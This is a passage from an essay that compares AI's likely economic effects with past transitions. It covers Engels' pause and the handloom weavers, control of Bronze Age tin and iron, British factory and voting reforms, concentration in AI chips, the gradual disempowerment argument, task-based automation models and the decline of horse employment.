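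The usual explanation is that Ricardo changed his mind because he saw what happened to the weavers. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* both say he witnessed it first-hand. Both draw on an article by Acemoglu and Johnson, which says the same. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, around the height of the weavers' protests, but they admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. The explanation is plausible, but his argument resembles Barton's and relies on arithmetic, not evidence about weaving.

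### Engels' pause

The weavers were a small part of the workforce, so their ruin doesn't show that workers in general did badly. The claim that they did is known as Engels' pause: for several decades, output per worker rose much faster than real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named it after Friedrich Engels and gave these figures:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
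|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

He found no growth in real wages from 1800 to 1830, the worst part of the pause. Over the first half of the century, the share of national income going to profits about doubled from its late 18th-century level, to over 40%.

Allen uses a model to explain both the pause in wage growth and its end. New machines made capital more valuable, but there wasn't enough of it to equip a growing population with machines, housing and cities, so the owners of capital earned high profits. They saved and invested part of these profits, and after several decades capital had caught up with technology and wages could rise along with output. When Allen removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, so even on his account machines weren't the only cause.

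The wage figures are uncertain. The 12% comes from Charles Feinstein, who combined many pay records with a cost-of-living index. Crafts lists other estimates for the same sixty years: 18% when Allen applies his own price index to Feinstein's wages, 35% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5% from Gregory Clark. Crafts also recalculated Allen's figure for output per worker and got 39% instead of 46%. On Clark's figures, there was no overall shortfall, and workers did better than anyone else. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that even Clark's series shows that wages stopped rising for a time.

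Crafts instead objects that Allen used the wrong prices to work out who gained. Suppose a mill worker's wage stays at 120 pence a week while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. His wage buys as much bread as before, but his employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay it. We should compare wages with the price of what the worker buys to find out how well he lives, and with the price of what he makes to find out what share of the product he gets.

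According to Crafts, output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840. Wages rose by 40% when adjusted for the prices of British output, but by only 27% when adjusted for the cost of living. He concludes that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Profits took a larger share at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to less than 9% in 1860.

If Crafts is right, factory owners did not get rich by taking the workers' share. But this is little guide to how people lived, because by his own figures the purchasing power of wages rose by only 14% in the sixty years to 1830, which is longer than a working life.

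ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (December 2025) draws a more cheerful conclusion from similar evidence. It blames slow wage growth on bad harvests, slow productivity growth and debt from the Napoleonic Wars, and says there wasn't enough new output for anyone to capture. The productivity point is good. The piece also quotes a 1983 article that found large gains for workers after 1820, but Feinstein's later work was largely a reply to this kind of optimism. ITIF also suggests that we should distrust the idea because of Engels's politics, which is a poor argument because Allen's case rests on national accounts.

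Population is a better alternative explanation than harvests or debt. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that the English population could grow by 0.4% a year without pushing wages down before 1760, and by 1.5% a year afterwards. Crafts calculates that the population growth of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier times, whereas they actually rose by about 12%. Without industrialisation, then, the average worker might have been much poorer, but the power loom could still have ruined individual handloom weavers by 1830.

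On both readings, the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to a fast transition. If wages grew slowly because productivity did, we can't infer whether workers will fall behind when productivity grows rapidly.

### Disease in the towns

Wages also don't measure the harm from filthy living conditions. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of it 33 privies served 7,095 people, or 215 people each. Life expectancy at birth around 1841 was about 41 years in England and Wales, 45 in Surrey and about 25 in Manchester, according to official life tables. Most of the difference came from deaths in infancy and childhood.

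Towns had been deadly for centuries, so industry didn't create the whole gap, but it did draw many more people into towns. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) argue that the towns also became deadlier, with life expectancy in large provincial cities falling from 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. Romola Davenport (2020) doubts that crowding and dirt caused this, because deaths among young children rose in the countryside too. She suspects scarlet fever. Whatever the cause, a family that moved from Surrey to Manchester for higher pay was putting its children at much greater risk of dying.

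### Is harm the normal pattern?

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that technology has been good for people in the long run. But it claims that farming harmed the vast majority of those it immediately affected for about 10,000 years, and that industry did the same for about a century. If AI is like these technologies, the post argues, we should expect it to do harm first, perhaps for a much shorter time but more intensely. The post gives two-to-one odds that, even if superintelligent AI has led to a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it clearly did more harm than good for a time.

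The post makes exceptions for vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, which helped people from the start and kept helping, and suggests that refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles may have done so too. It argues that these things directly benefit whoever gets them. Technologies that change production or coordination mostly give power to people who already have some, and those people can use it against others. AI could belong to both groups, since the same system may help discover a drug and monitor a warehouse worker.

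Several commenters objected. One argued that even sanitation could do harm, because populations that gained it before they had better farming outgrew their food supply. Another doubted that iron fits the pattern and thought electricity and telecommunications spread with few early losers. This commenter also questioned how many of the harms of industry were new, since cities had long been unhealthy and children had always worked.

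Some of the post's historical claims are too strong. It says that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840, but textiles, metals and machine-making together accounted for only 13.4% of jobs in 1851, and many of those weren't in factories. The claim that most people affected by industry lost out is also doubtful. Allen finds that building labourers in Lancashire earned about the same as weavers in 1770 and that their real wages then rose steadily. By the middle of the nineteenth century, they earned three or four times as much as a handloom weaver. Skeletal evidence doesn't support the claim that farming greatly worsened health for 10,000 years, and Marciniak and colleagues found that Europeans' heights had begun to recover by the Copper Age.

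The selection of cases is another weakness. The author took the wider list of transitions from ChatGPT and then asked it whether there was a plausible case that each had done harm at first, which the author admits was a leading question. The trend from 10,000 years to 100 years also has only two points, so it gives almost no indication of how long a third period of harm would last. It is still hard to dispute the weaker claim that a technology can benefit a society enormously while ruining a large group of people who never recover.

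### Could it have gone better?

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that harm is common but argue that it is not inevitable. They say workers gain from new technology only if inventors develop the right kinds of machines and workers have enough power to claim a share of the proceeds.

The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add another ten. Then the owner installs machines that make 200 yards with two people watching them. Average output per worker rises from 10 yards to 100. But a third person would have almost nothing to do, so the marginal product of labour, which is what one more worker adds, is now close to zero. Employers base hiring and pay on this marginal product. Wages may therefore fall while output per worker rises, unless the cheaper cloth creates work elsewhere or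 new technologies create new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Johnson think this happened on a large scale only after about 1850, with railways and heavy industry. Crafts sees new tasks earlier, citing a rise in lower-middle-class families from 8.6% to 15.4% of the total between 1798 and 1846.

The second condition is about bargaining. Mill owners informally agreed not to hire people who had quit another local mill, while the law stopped workers from organising for much of this period. A worker in that position had to accept the wage he was offered, however productive he was.

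This explanation seems right about working conditions, such as hours and discipline, but less convincing about when wages recovered. Acemoglu and Johnson report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s, about thirty years before most working men in the towns could vote. Allen's model also produces both the pause in wage growth and the recovery without any role for bargaining. Power may have affected how much workers gained, but something else probably started the rise in wages.

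Their claim that the direction of invention was a choice is also hard to test. Some alternatives did exist, such as the spinning jenny, which was small enough for a cottage. Spinners complained to Parliament in 1780 that the jennies belonged to the poor and the patent machines to the rich. But nobody decided on behalf of the country which machines to develop. Inventors pursued what was profitable, which in weaving meant replacing expensive men. A government would have had to change what was profitable to change the outcome, and few people in 1800 would have known how.

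### Who is exposed to AI?

International Monetary Fund economists estimate that AI may affect as many as 40% of jobs worldwide. The most exposed workers include programmers, translators, customer service staff, bookkeepers and clerks. "Exposed" means that AI can do or help with many of a job's tasks, so it could replace these workers or complement them. In 1780, spinners and weavers were both highly exposed to the spinning machine, which was a substitute for spinners but a complement to weavers.

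Acemoglu, Johnson and the economist David Autor hope that AI will complement the work of people without university degrees. In Knowable Magazine, Autor gives the example of a health worker with no experience of lung ultrasound who can get good images using an AI tool. The economist Anton Korinek replies that AI would no longer complement these workers once it could do any cognitive task. Even a helpful tool doesn't guarantee higher pay. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative argues that workers would still need bargaining power to get their share of the gains, and that employers may use AI to watch them more closely.

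So far the clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked monthly employment using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that from late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. In their update of August 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they also state in its title that there is no widespread displacement.

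Other researchers see little sign of AI in broader statistics. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of jobs in the American economy had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. Unemployment among recent graduates was between 5 and 6% that year, high compared with the rest of the workforce but well below its level after the 2008 financial crisis. It had also begun to compare unfavorably with other workers' unemployment before ChatGPT was released.

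These findings are more compatible than they seem. If a fifth of young workers would normally have the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall affects about 4% of young workers. Many of them will take other jobs, and someone with a computer science degree who works in a café doesn't count as unemployed.

It is less clear that AI caused the shortfall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology firms were concluding that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work is another possible cause, because most jobs that a chatbot can help with can also be done from home. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large American firm who sat near their teammates got noticeably more feedback on their code, and that junior engineers benefited most. If remote work makes beginners more expensive to train, firms may prefer to hire experienced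 people, whether or not they use AI.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested for this in 2025 by leaving out jobs that people can do remotely and, in another test, technology firms. The pattern remained, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to remote work or to the slump in technology hiring, though either could account for part of it, especially in software. A better test would compare firms in the same industry that brought staff back to the office with firms that didn't. If AI is the main cause, young workers should have lost ground at both kinds of firm.

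Whether a transition appears to harm workers can depend on which statistics we look at. Between 1820 and 1831 the pay of handloom weavers fell but their number didn't, so anyone who counted only jobs would have concluded that the power loom was doing no harm. In the American payroll data up to 2025, employment of young people fell in exposed jobs, but the pay of those who had such jobs barely changed. Modern firms seldom cut wages, and they find it easier to stop hiring. The harm then falls on people who never get the job, who are harder to find in the records than a weaver whose wage has dropped from 240 pence to 75.

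## Who controlled the new technology, from bronze to computer chips

Lancashire mill owners could set the pace of work and punish lateness because they owned the machines. Many archaeologists think Bronze Age rulers gained power in a similar way, by controlling metal and the routes it travelled. In both cases, how people fared depended partly on who controlled the new technology and whether anyone could make them share it.

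### Common copper, rare tin

Bronze was only about 10% tin, but the tin made it harder than copper and easier to cast. *Tin from Uluburun shipwreck shows small-scale commodity exchange fueled continental tin supply* (Powell, Frachetti and colleagues, 2022) reports that tin is more than 30 times rarer than copper in the Earth's crust and that most deposits lay far from the big cities of the time. The paper compares tin's strategic importance then to that of crude oil today.

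The Uluburun ship sank off the coast of Turkey around 1320 BCE with ten tonnes of copper and one tonne of tin on board, enough to make bronze swords for almost 5,000 soldiers. Powell and colleagues traced a third of the tin to Central Asia and the rest to mountains in Turkey. Berger, Kaniuth and colleagues (2023), in *Why Central Asia's Mushiston is not a source*, reject the Powell team's view that a mine in Tajikistan supplied some of the tin.

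The origin of tin from three other wrecks, off Israel, is clearer. In *From Land's End to the Levant*, Williams, Montesanto and colleagues (2025) matched it to ores from Cornwall and Devon. They found no evidence that Britain traded directly with the eastern Mediterranean, so the tin probably changed hands many times on the way.

### Metal and rulers

A ruler who held a harbour or a mountain pass could tax or seize the metal that went through it, and then arm followers with bronze weapons. Scandinavians had to import their metal, and *The Nordic Bronze Age* links the boats that carried it to a social structure that favoured elite control. Those followers could then take other goods too. DeLong describes the rulers of agrarian societies as gangs who demanded about a third of everyone's crops and craftwork.

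The best evidence of control over bronze comes from palaces. Clay tablets from Pylos in Greece, written around 1200 BCE, list about 400 smiths and the bronze that palace officials gave them to work. Some smiths received none. Another tablet records officials collecting bronze from temples to make points for spears and javelins.

Rulers had much less control near the mines. Tin ore has been found at ordinary farming settlements in Cornwall, and Williams and colleagues think farmers dug it from many small stream beds. They say it is still unclear who benefited from the early trade. The Central Asian mines were in regions with no known states, though Hittite officials in Anatolia collected tin as tax. Metal also circulated among people who weren't rich. Live Science's *Metal money wasn't just for the rich in Bronze Age Europe* describes research by Nicola Ialongo and Giancarlo Lago, who used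 buried metal hoards to study how ordinary communities lived.

### Did metal create the first states?

The historian Florin Curta considers metallurgy primarily a social revolution, and sees inequality and war as direct results of the trade and competition that came with it. Some economists argue that the metal trade also helped create the first cities. They find that cities were more likely to appear along routes between mines and fertile land, where a new elite could tax passing goods.

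The dates don't fit a simple version of this theory well. Tin bronze came into regular use in western Asia only around 3000 BCE, when Mesopotamia already had cities and writing. The fit is better if the theory includes earlier metals, such as copper containing arsenic. But Egyptians built the Great Pyramid more than a thousand years before they switched fully to tin bronze. Britain made that switch around 2200–2100 BCE, before anywhere else in Europe, and had no cities for another two thousand years. The Maya built cities and developed writing without metal tools.

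So bronze was neither necessary nor sufficient for cities and states. It may still have strengthened rulers where farmland could feed a large population and imported metal had to pass through a few points.

### Did cheap iron give power to ordinary people?

The Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe had been comparing ancient and modern transitions since the 1930s. In his popular book *What Happened in History* (1942), he argued that cheap iron gave ordinary people access to metal tools and weapons that had mostly belonged to the rich. Age of Revolutions (2020) quotes his view that each archaeological age began with an economic revolution "of the same kind" as the Industrial Revolution.

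According to Neil Faulkner, a Marxist archaeologist, bronze was so expensive that most farmers kept using wood and stone. Iron ore was abundant, and once people knew how to smelt it, a farmer could build a small furnace at home. Iron tools made farm work much more productive, and a ruler could no longer keep people from getting metal just by controlling the tin trade.

Iron was still rare and valuable around 1500 BCE, and it took roughly another thousand years to come into general use across much of Eurasia. Smelting it took a lot of charcoal and labour. Plain iron is also no harder than good bronze, so smiths had to learn to turn it into steel by adding carbon.

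Cheap iron was useful to emperors too. OER Project's *The Iron Age* describes how cheap iron helped equip large imperial armies, and how Rome and Han China relied on iron tools to feed their cities. In some Greek city-states, farmers who could afford their own arms gained political rights, as Childe's argument would predict. But their helmets were still bronze, and the Assyrians of the same period used iron weapons to build an empire.

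Control of iron depended on how people produced it as well as on how much ore there was. European smiths worked iron in small furnaces and could be independent. Chinese ironmasters learned to cast it in large furnaces, which needed far more capital and organisation, and in 117 BCE the Han government made iron a state monopoly. Faulkner himself thinks Childe had inadequate data and relied on a rather lifeless version of Marxism. Childe was probably right that cheap iron weakened one source of elite power, but rulers found other sources of power.

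### The collapse around 1200 BCE

Within a few decades of 1200 BCE, fire destroyed most of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, the Hittites abandoned their capital, and attackers destroyed the trading city of Ugarit in Syria. Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. Egypt survived but lost its empire in the Levant.

One explanation is that these societies depended too much on trade. A palace that relied on imported tin to arm its soldiers, and on trade with other palaces to pay for it, could fail because a distant partner had failed. The Hittites also relied on imported grain, and the pharaoh Merneptah claimed to have sent them some to keep their country alive.

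But the tin trade had survived earlier shocks. *Isotope systematics and chemical composition of tin ingots from Mochlos (Crete)* proposes that when eastern routes failed, Mediterranean traders found new supplies in Europe, including Cornwall. After about 1500 BCE, southern Iraq seems to have relied mainly on recycling old bronze. Bronze objects made after the collapse generally contain a normal amount of tin, which counts against the older theory that a tin shortage brought down the palaces and forced people to use iron.

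The Bronze Age collapse had other causes. Sturt Manning and colleagues (2023) found signs of an exceptional drought around 1198–1196 BCE in tree rings from central Turkey, close to the end of the Hittite state. Egyptian inscriptions describe attacks by peoples from the sea, some of whom may have been fleeing hunger. Trade links probably helped local disasters spread, but there is little evidence that a break in the tin supply started them.

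### From the first mills to the vote

Mill owners did not keep unlimited control of British factories, but it took a very long time to restrict them.

| Year | What happened | Years since Cromford |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright founds his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford | 0 |
| 1799–1800 | Parliament bans workers from combining to raise wages | 28 |
| 1802 | A 12-hour daily limit for apprentices in cotton mills, with no effective inspection | 31 |
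| 1824 | Parliament repeals the ban on unions, but restricts them again the next year | 53 |
| 1832 | The vote for many middle-class men | 61 |
| 1833 | A ban on children under nine in most textile mills, with four inspectors to enforce it | 62 |
| 1847 | A ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 76 |
| 1867 | The vote for many working men in towns | 96 |
| 1871 | Secure legal status for unions | 100 |
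| 1884 | The vote for many working men in the countryside | 113 |
| 1918 | The vote for nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 | 147 |

A ten-year-old who started work at Cromford mill in 1772 would have been 71 when the first factory inspectors took up their posts. Workers campaigned hard throughout this period. In 1842 the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, gave Parliament a petition with over three million signatures, and MPs refused to hear them. Five of the Chartists' six demands had become law by 1918, but most of the 1842 signers had died by then.

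### Did rulers give way because they needed people?

One argument is that owners and governments made concessions because they needed the people demanding them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly. States needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they had reason to educate them, extend their rights and keep them reasonably content.

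This fits some of the British evidence. A strike hurts an owner only if the owner needs the strikers. In 1918, politicians found it very hard to deny the vote to men who had just fought in the trenches, many of whom could not vote before the war. Taxes explain less, because most workers paid no income tax until the Second World War, though they did pay taxes on goods like beer and tea.

Fear was another motive. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that western elites extended the vote to head off revolution. But the first factory laws protected children, who could not vote or threaten a revolution. Religious campaigners did much to get these laws passed, as did landowners who were happy to restrict manufacturers.

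Rulers have also needed people and treated them terribly. The palaces at Pylos depended on farmers and textile workers, and plantation owners depended on slaves. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the 14th century, English peasants gradually became free, while lords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse, by leaving, striking or organising.

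### Chips, data centres and a few developers

*Bronze Age Britain traded tin with the Mediterranean shows new study* (Roberts and Williams, 2025) calls tin "the critical mineral of the ancient world". A comparison with AI chips is an inference from these archaeologists' evidence, and none of them makes it.

AI is similar in that a few suppliers control something everyone else needs. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's $96 billion quarterly revenue, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026).

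The chips then go to a few buyers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 750,000 American homes. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model on that scale.

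AI chips are in some ways easier to control than tin was. Farmers could dig tin ore from a stream with simple tools, but nobody can make an advanced chip at home. Smiths could also melt down old swords and reuse the metal, while an old chip can't be recast as a better one. However, existing chips would keep working for years if a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan. Like the palaces, AI companies would probably not fail just because one supply route closed, but they would have fewer alternative suppliers than the tin merchants did.

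Governments have broken up private concentrations of power before. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by 1880, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Participants in the workshop that Lempert and colleagues describe used the monopolies of that period as a case study and discussed whether AI might develop in the same way.

### Open models and falling prices

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. These open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Xiaomi claimed that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on a widely used index of AI ability, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, gave the leading closed model, Anthropic's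 Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58.

The price of an AI capability can fall extremely fast. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test, at an estimated cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 98% for $0.52 per puzzle, a result verified by ARC Prize, which runs the test. This is a single test, and prices for other work have not necessarily fallen as much.

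If open models are like iron, the history of iron suggests that they will spread power only partly. This is also an inference, since Childe and his critics were not writing about AI. Running a published model on your own computer is a bit like smelting iron in a backyard furnace, but training a leading model is more like casting iron in Han China, because it takes equipment that only a large organisation can assemble. Companies can stop publishing new weights, though they can't recall those they have already published.

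Owning a tool helps people more than a low price does. A farmer with an iron axe could keep using it even if he fell out with the smith who made it. Someone who pays a company for access to a closed model may get a much better tool for very little money, but the company can change the model, raise the price or close the account.

### What if institutions no longer need people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if AI remains cheap and widely available, people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They distinguish two ways in which people influence institutions. Explicit influence includes voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Implicit influence exists because economies and states cannot function without human work and judgement. People hardly notice it because it has always been there.

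States depend on their citizens for taxes and for carrying out orders. If AI did most paid work, governments would collect their taxes from AI businesses and would have less reason to care whether people were educated or productive. If AI ran surveillance and weapons, rulers would depend less on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. Soldiers often do obey, as the cavalry did when they charged a crowd asking for the vote in Manchester in 1819, but a ruler can't be sure of it in advance, and that uncertainty gives citizens some protection.

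Kulveit and colleagues don't think the obvious remedies are safe. Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve an economic problem, but it would also give the state more power over people, who would depend on it for their living while it no longer depended on them. Making each AI system do what its owner wants wouldn't be enough either, because firms and governments would still compete to replace people wherever AI was cheaper or faster.

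Their closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from something like oil and so has less need to tax its citizens. Many such states are autocratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that relying on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross (2012) finds that oil has made democracy less likely, but mainly since about 1980. If Norway is a good guide, having strong institutions before the new income arrives matters a great deal.

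Democracies also spend heavily on people who do no paid work. Pensioners have little economic leverage, but they vote in large numbers and often do very well. This counts against any claim that governments serve only those whose labour they need. It is less reassuring about a world in which almost nobody's labour is needed, because today's pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves.

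*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is questionable. British workers rioted, petitioned and organised long before they could vote, and people who were losing their jobs and influence to AI might well disrupt its development or elect politicians who would restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be hard to sustain, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

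The historical part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is too simple if it means that institutions serve people whenever the institutions need them. Bronze Age palaces and slave plantations needed their workers but did not serve them. But the people who won concessions in Britain usually had something to withhold, and it would be risky to rely on votes and laws alone if that were no longer true. Governments still need people who work. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of it from wages. A steep and lasting fall in that share, as taxes on AI companies replaced it, would be an early sign that the dependence Kulveit and colleagues describe was weakening.

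## What changes when machines do cognitive work

Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy in which AI does most of the paid work. No earlier technology came close to that. The usual explanation is that earlier machines replaced muscle, or took over one narrow routine, and left the thinking to people. Workers who lost their jobs to a machine could move to the many other jobs that still needed a human mind. If AI can do the thinking too, we can't assume that new jobs will appear just because they did before.

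### Muscle and mind

Reason's *Will They Take Our Jobs?* describes an argument that Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made popular. Steam power replaced human brawn, but factories needed people to tend the machines, and new industries needed staff. Computers have since begun to replace brains. *AI and the Economy* similarly argues that machines used to substitute for physical effort and complement thinking, while AI increasingly substitutes for thinking.

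The contrast between machines that replace muscle and machines that replace thought is too simple even for the Industrial Revolution. Water wheels and horses had done heavy work for centuries before steam. The spinning mule and the power loom replaced trained hands and eyes as much as strength. In the early 1800s, the Jacquard loom used punched cards to select which threads to lift for a pattern, a job an assistant had previously done by hand.

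Other technologies took over mental work more directly. Writing reduced how much people had to remember, which worried Plato's Socrates, but it also made possible larger administrations that needed scribes. Printing took away copyists' livelihoods and created work for typesetters, proofreaders, booksellers and many more authors.

Arithmetic is a closer parallel to AI. Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was usually a person. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony compiled huge mathematical tables by breaking the work into steps so simple that most of his staff only had to add and subtract. From the 1930s, the American agency that later became NASA employed hundreds of women to do calculations for its engineers. Electronic machines then eliminated the occupation within a few decades. But cheap arithmetic made it worthwhile to calculate far more things, so demand grew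 for engineers, statisticians and programmers, and some of the women learned to program the machines that had replaced them. Spreadsheets later had a similar effect in accounting, reducing the work for bookkeeping clerks and increasing it for accountants.

Machines have long done mental work, but they took it over one task at a time. A calculator left people to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant. Advanced AI would be different because it could also do the steps before and after each task.

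*Closer to Language than Steam* argues that AI resembles writing and will mostly complement human thought. Only the first of its two formulas supports this conclusion. In that formula, output is human mental capacity multiplied by knowledge and effort, each raised to a power, and AI makes the human capacity more productive. Output would be zero without any human capacity, so the formula assumes that people are indispensable. In the second formula, output is a sum over tasks, each done by either a person or an AI, so AI can replace people one task at a time until it does every task. The disagreement about advanced AI is largely about which formula will turn out to be right, and the paper doesn't test this.

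Writing and printing also added to shared knowledge, whereas AI might reduce it. Kallel and El Louadi discuss a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu and others in which people add a little to shared knowledge when they solve problems themselves, but not when AI gives them the answer. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats, and nobody has measured how much people in general reduce their own effort when AI is available.

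### Old tasks and new ones

Economists often think of a job as a bundle of tasks, because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. In the best-known model of this kind, by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, automation affects workers in three ways:

change in demand for labour ≈ productivity effect − displacement effect + new-task effect

The displacement effect is the work that people lose when a machine takes over their tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour when production gets cheaper, people buy more, and the tasks still in human hands expand. The new-task effect comes from work that didn't exist before, such as driving a train in 1830 or writing software in 1960. (The full model also allows for shifts between industries.)

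Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. Automation raises output to 105 but cuts labour's share from 60% to 55%. Workers now receive 57.75 units, so they are worse off although the economy is richer. If new tasks then raise their share to 58%, they receive 60.9 units, slightly more than before automation.

Machines that are only slightly more productive than the workers they replace can be worse for workers than machines that are much more productive. Self-checkout tills displace cashiers but save so little money that shoppers hardly buy more, so almost no productivity effect offsets the lost work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies". Very capable AI would have a much larger productivity effect, which would help workers as long as they still had some tasks to do.

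New tasks don't appear at a steady rate, either. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

A further problem arises if AI can do new tasks as soon as people think of them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old mental operations. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the reply and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do each of these could do the new job as soon as someone invented it.

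### From half the tasks to all of them

Suppose a person takes one hour to make one unit of something, and a machine does any automated task in a tenth of the time. The steps happen one after another, so we can add up the minutes.

| Share of tasks automated | Human minutes per unit | Machine minutes per unit | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 30 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
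| 99% | 0.6 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 10 |

With half the tasks automated, output per hour rises to 1.8 times its original level, and even an infinitely fast machine could only double the original output. With 90% automated, output rises to 5.3 times the original level, but human work still takes up over half the time needed to make each unit. Because the human part is the bottleneck, employers have good reason to pay for someone who does it quickly.

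Britain's well-paid handloom weavers were in this position around 1800, until the power loom automated the bottleneck.

Automating the last 10% of the work doesn't even double output, but it means the product no longer needs any human hours. People can still make it if they compete with the machine on price. If the machine makes a unit in six minutes for $2, no employer will pay a person more than $2 for the hour it takes them to make one. If the machine gets cheaper, that limit falls too.

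Workers can lose out well before that point. At 90% automation, each unit needs six minutes of human work instead of sixty, so the number of jobs stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much. If they don't, some workers need to find jobs making other products, and in the past they usually could. Advanced AI would automate the cognitive tasks in most industries, perhaps at around the same time, so a worker who left one industry might find the same tasks already automated in the next.

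### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had on farms once tractors arrived (*The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, 1983). He had earlier given the example of telephone exchanges, which once needed several thousand operators to connect a million long-distance calls and by 1979 needed a few dozen (*Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, 1979).

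For most of the industrial era, horses seemed quite safe from new technology:

| Year | Horses and mules in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1840 | about 3.5 million |
| 1900 | over 21 million |
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1940 | about 14.5 million |
| 1958 | under 3.4 million |

The figures for 1840 and 1900 come from an article by Brynjolfsson and McAfee that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes.

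*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains the growth in horse employment before 1920 with the same arguments that economists use to reassure workers. Canals reduced the number of horses needed per load, since a horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. But cheaper transport meant far more cargo, and overall demand for horses at least held steady. Railways eliminated some jobs, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. Yet English transport employed four times as many horses in 1901 as in 1851 because of the short trips to and from stations.

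Railways replaced horses at one task and complemented them at others. Engines in cars, trucks and tractors eventually replaced horses at nearly all their tasks, but this took decades. In 1915 a tractor maker assured farmers in a booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Anyone who had studied only the period up to 1900 would have concluded that new technology was good for horses.

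Leontief also noticed that productivity figures are misleading during such a change. The "productivity" of horses, measured as the harvest divided by the number of horses, rises as tractors replace them and is highest when one horse is left. High output per worker likewise doesn't prove that an economy needs its workers.

His forecast for people was wrong, or at least far too early. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, which seemed to support it, but the rate has mostly stayed well below that since. Computers in the 1980s were more like railways, which increased demand for horses, than like tractors, which replaced them.

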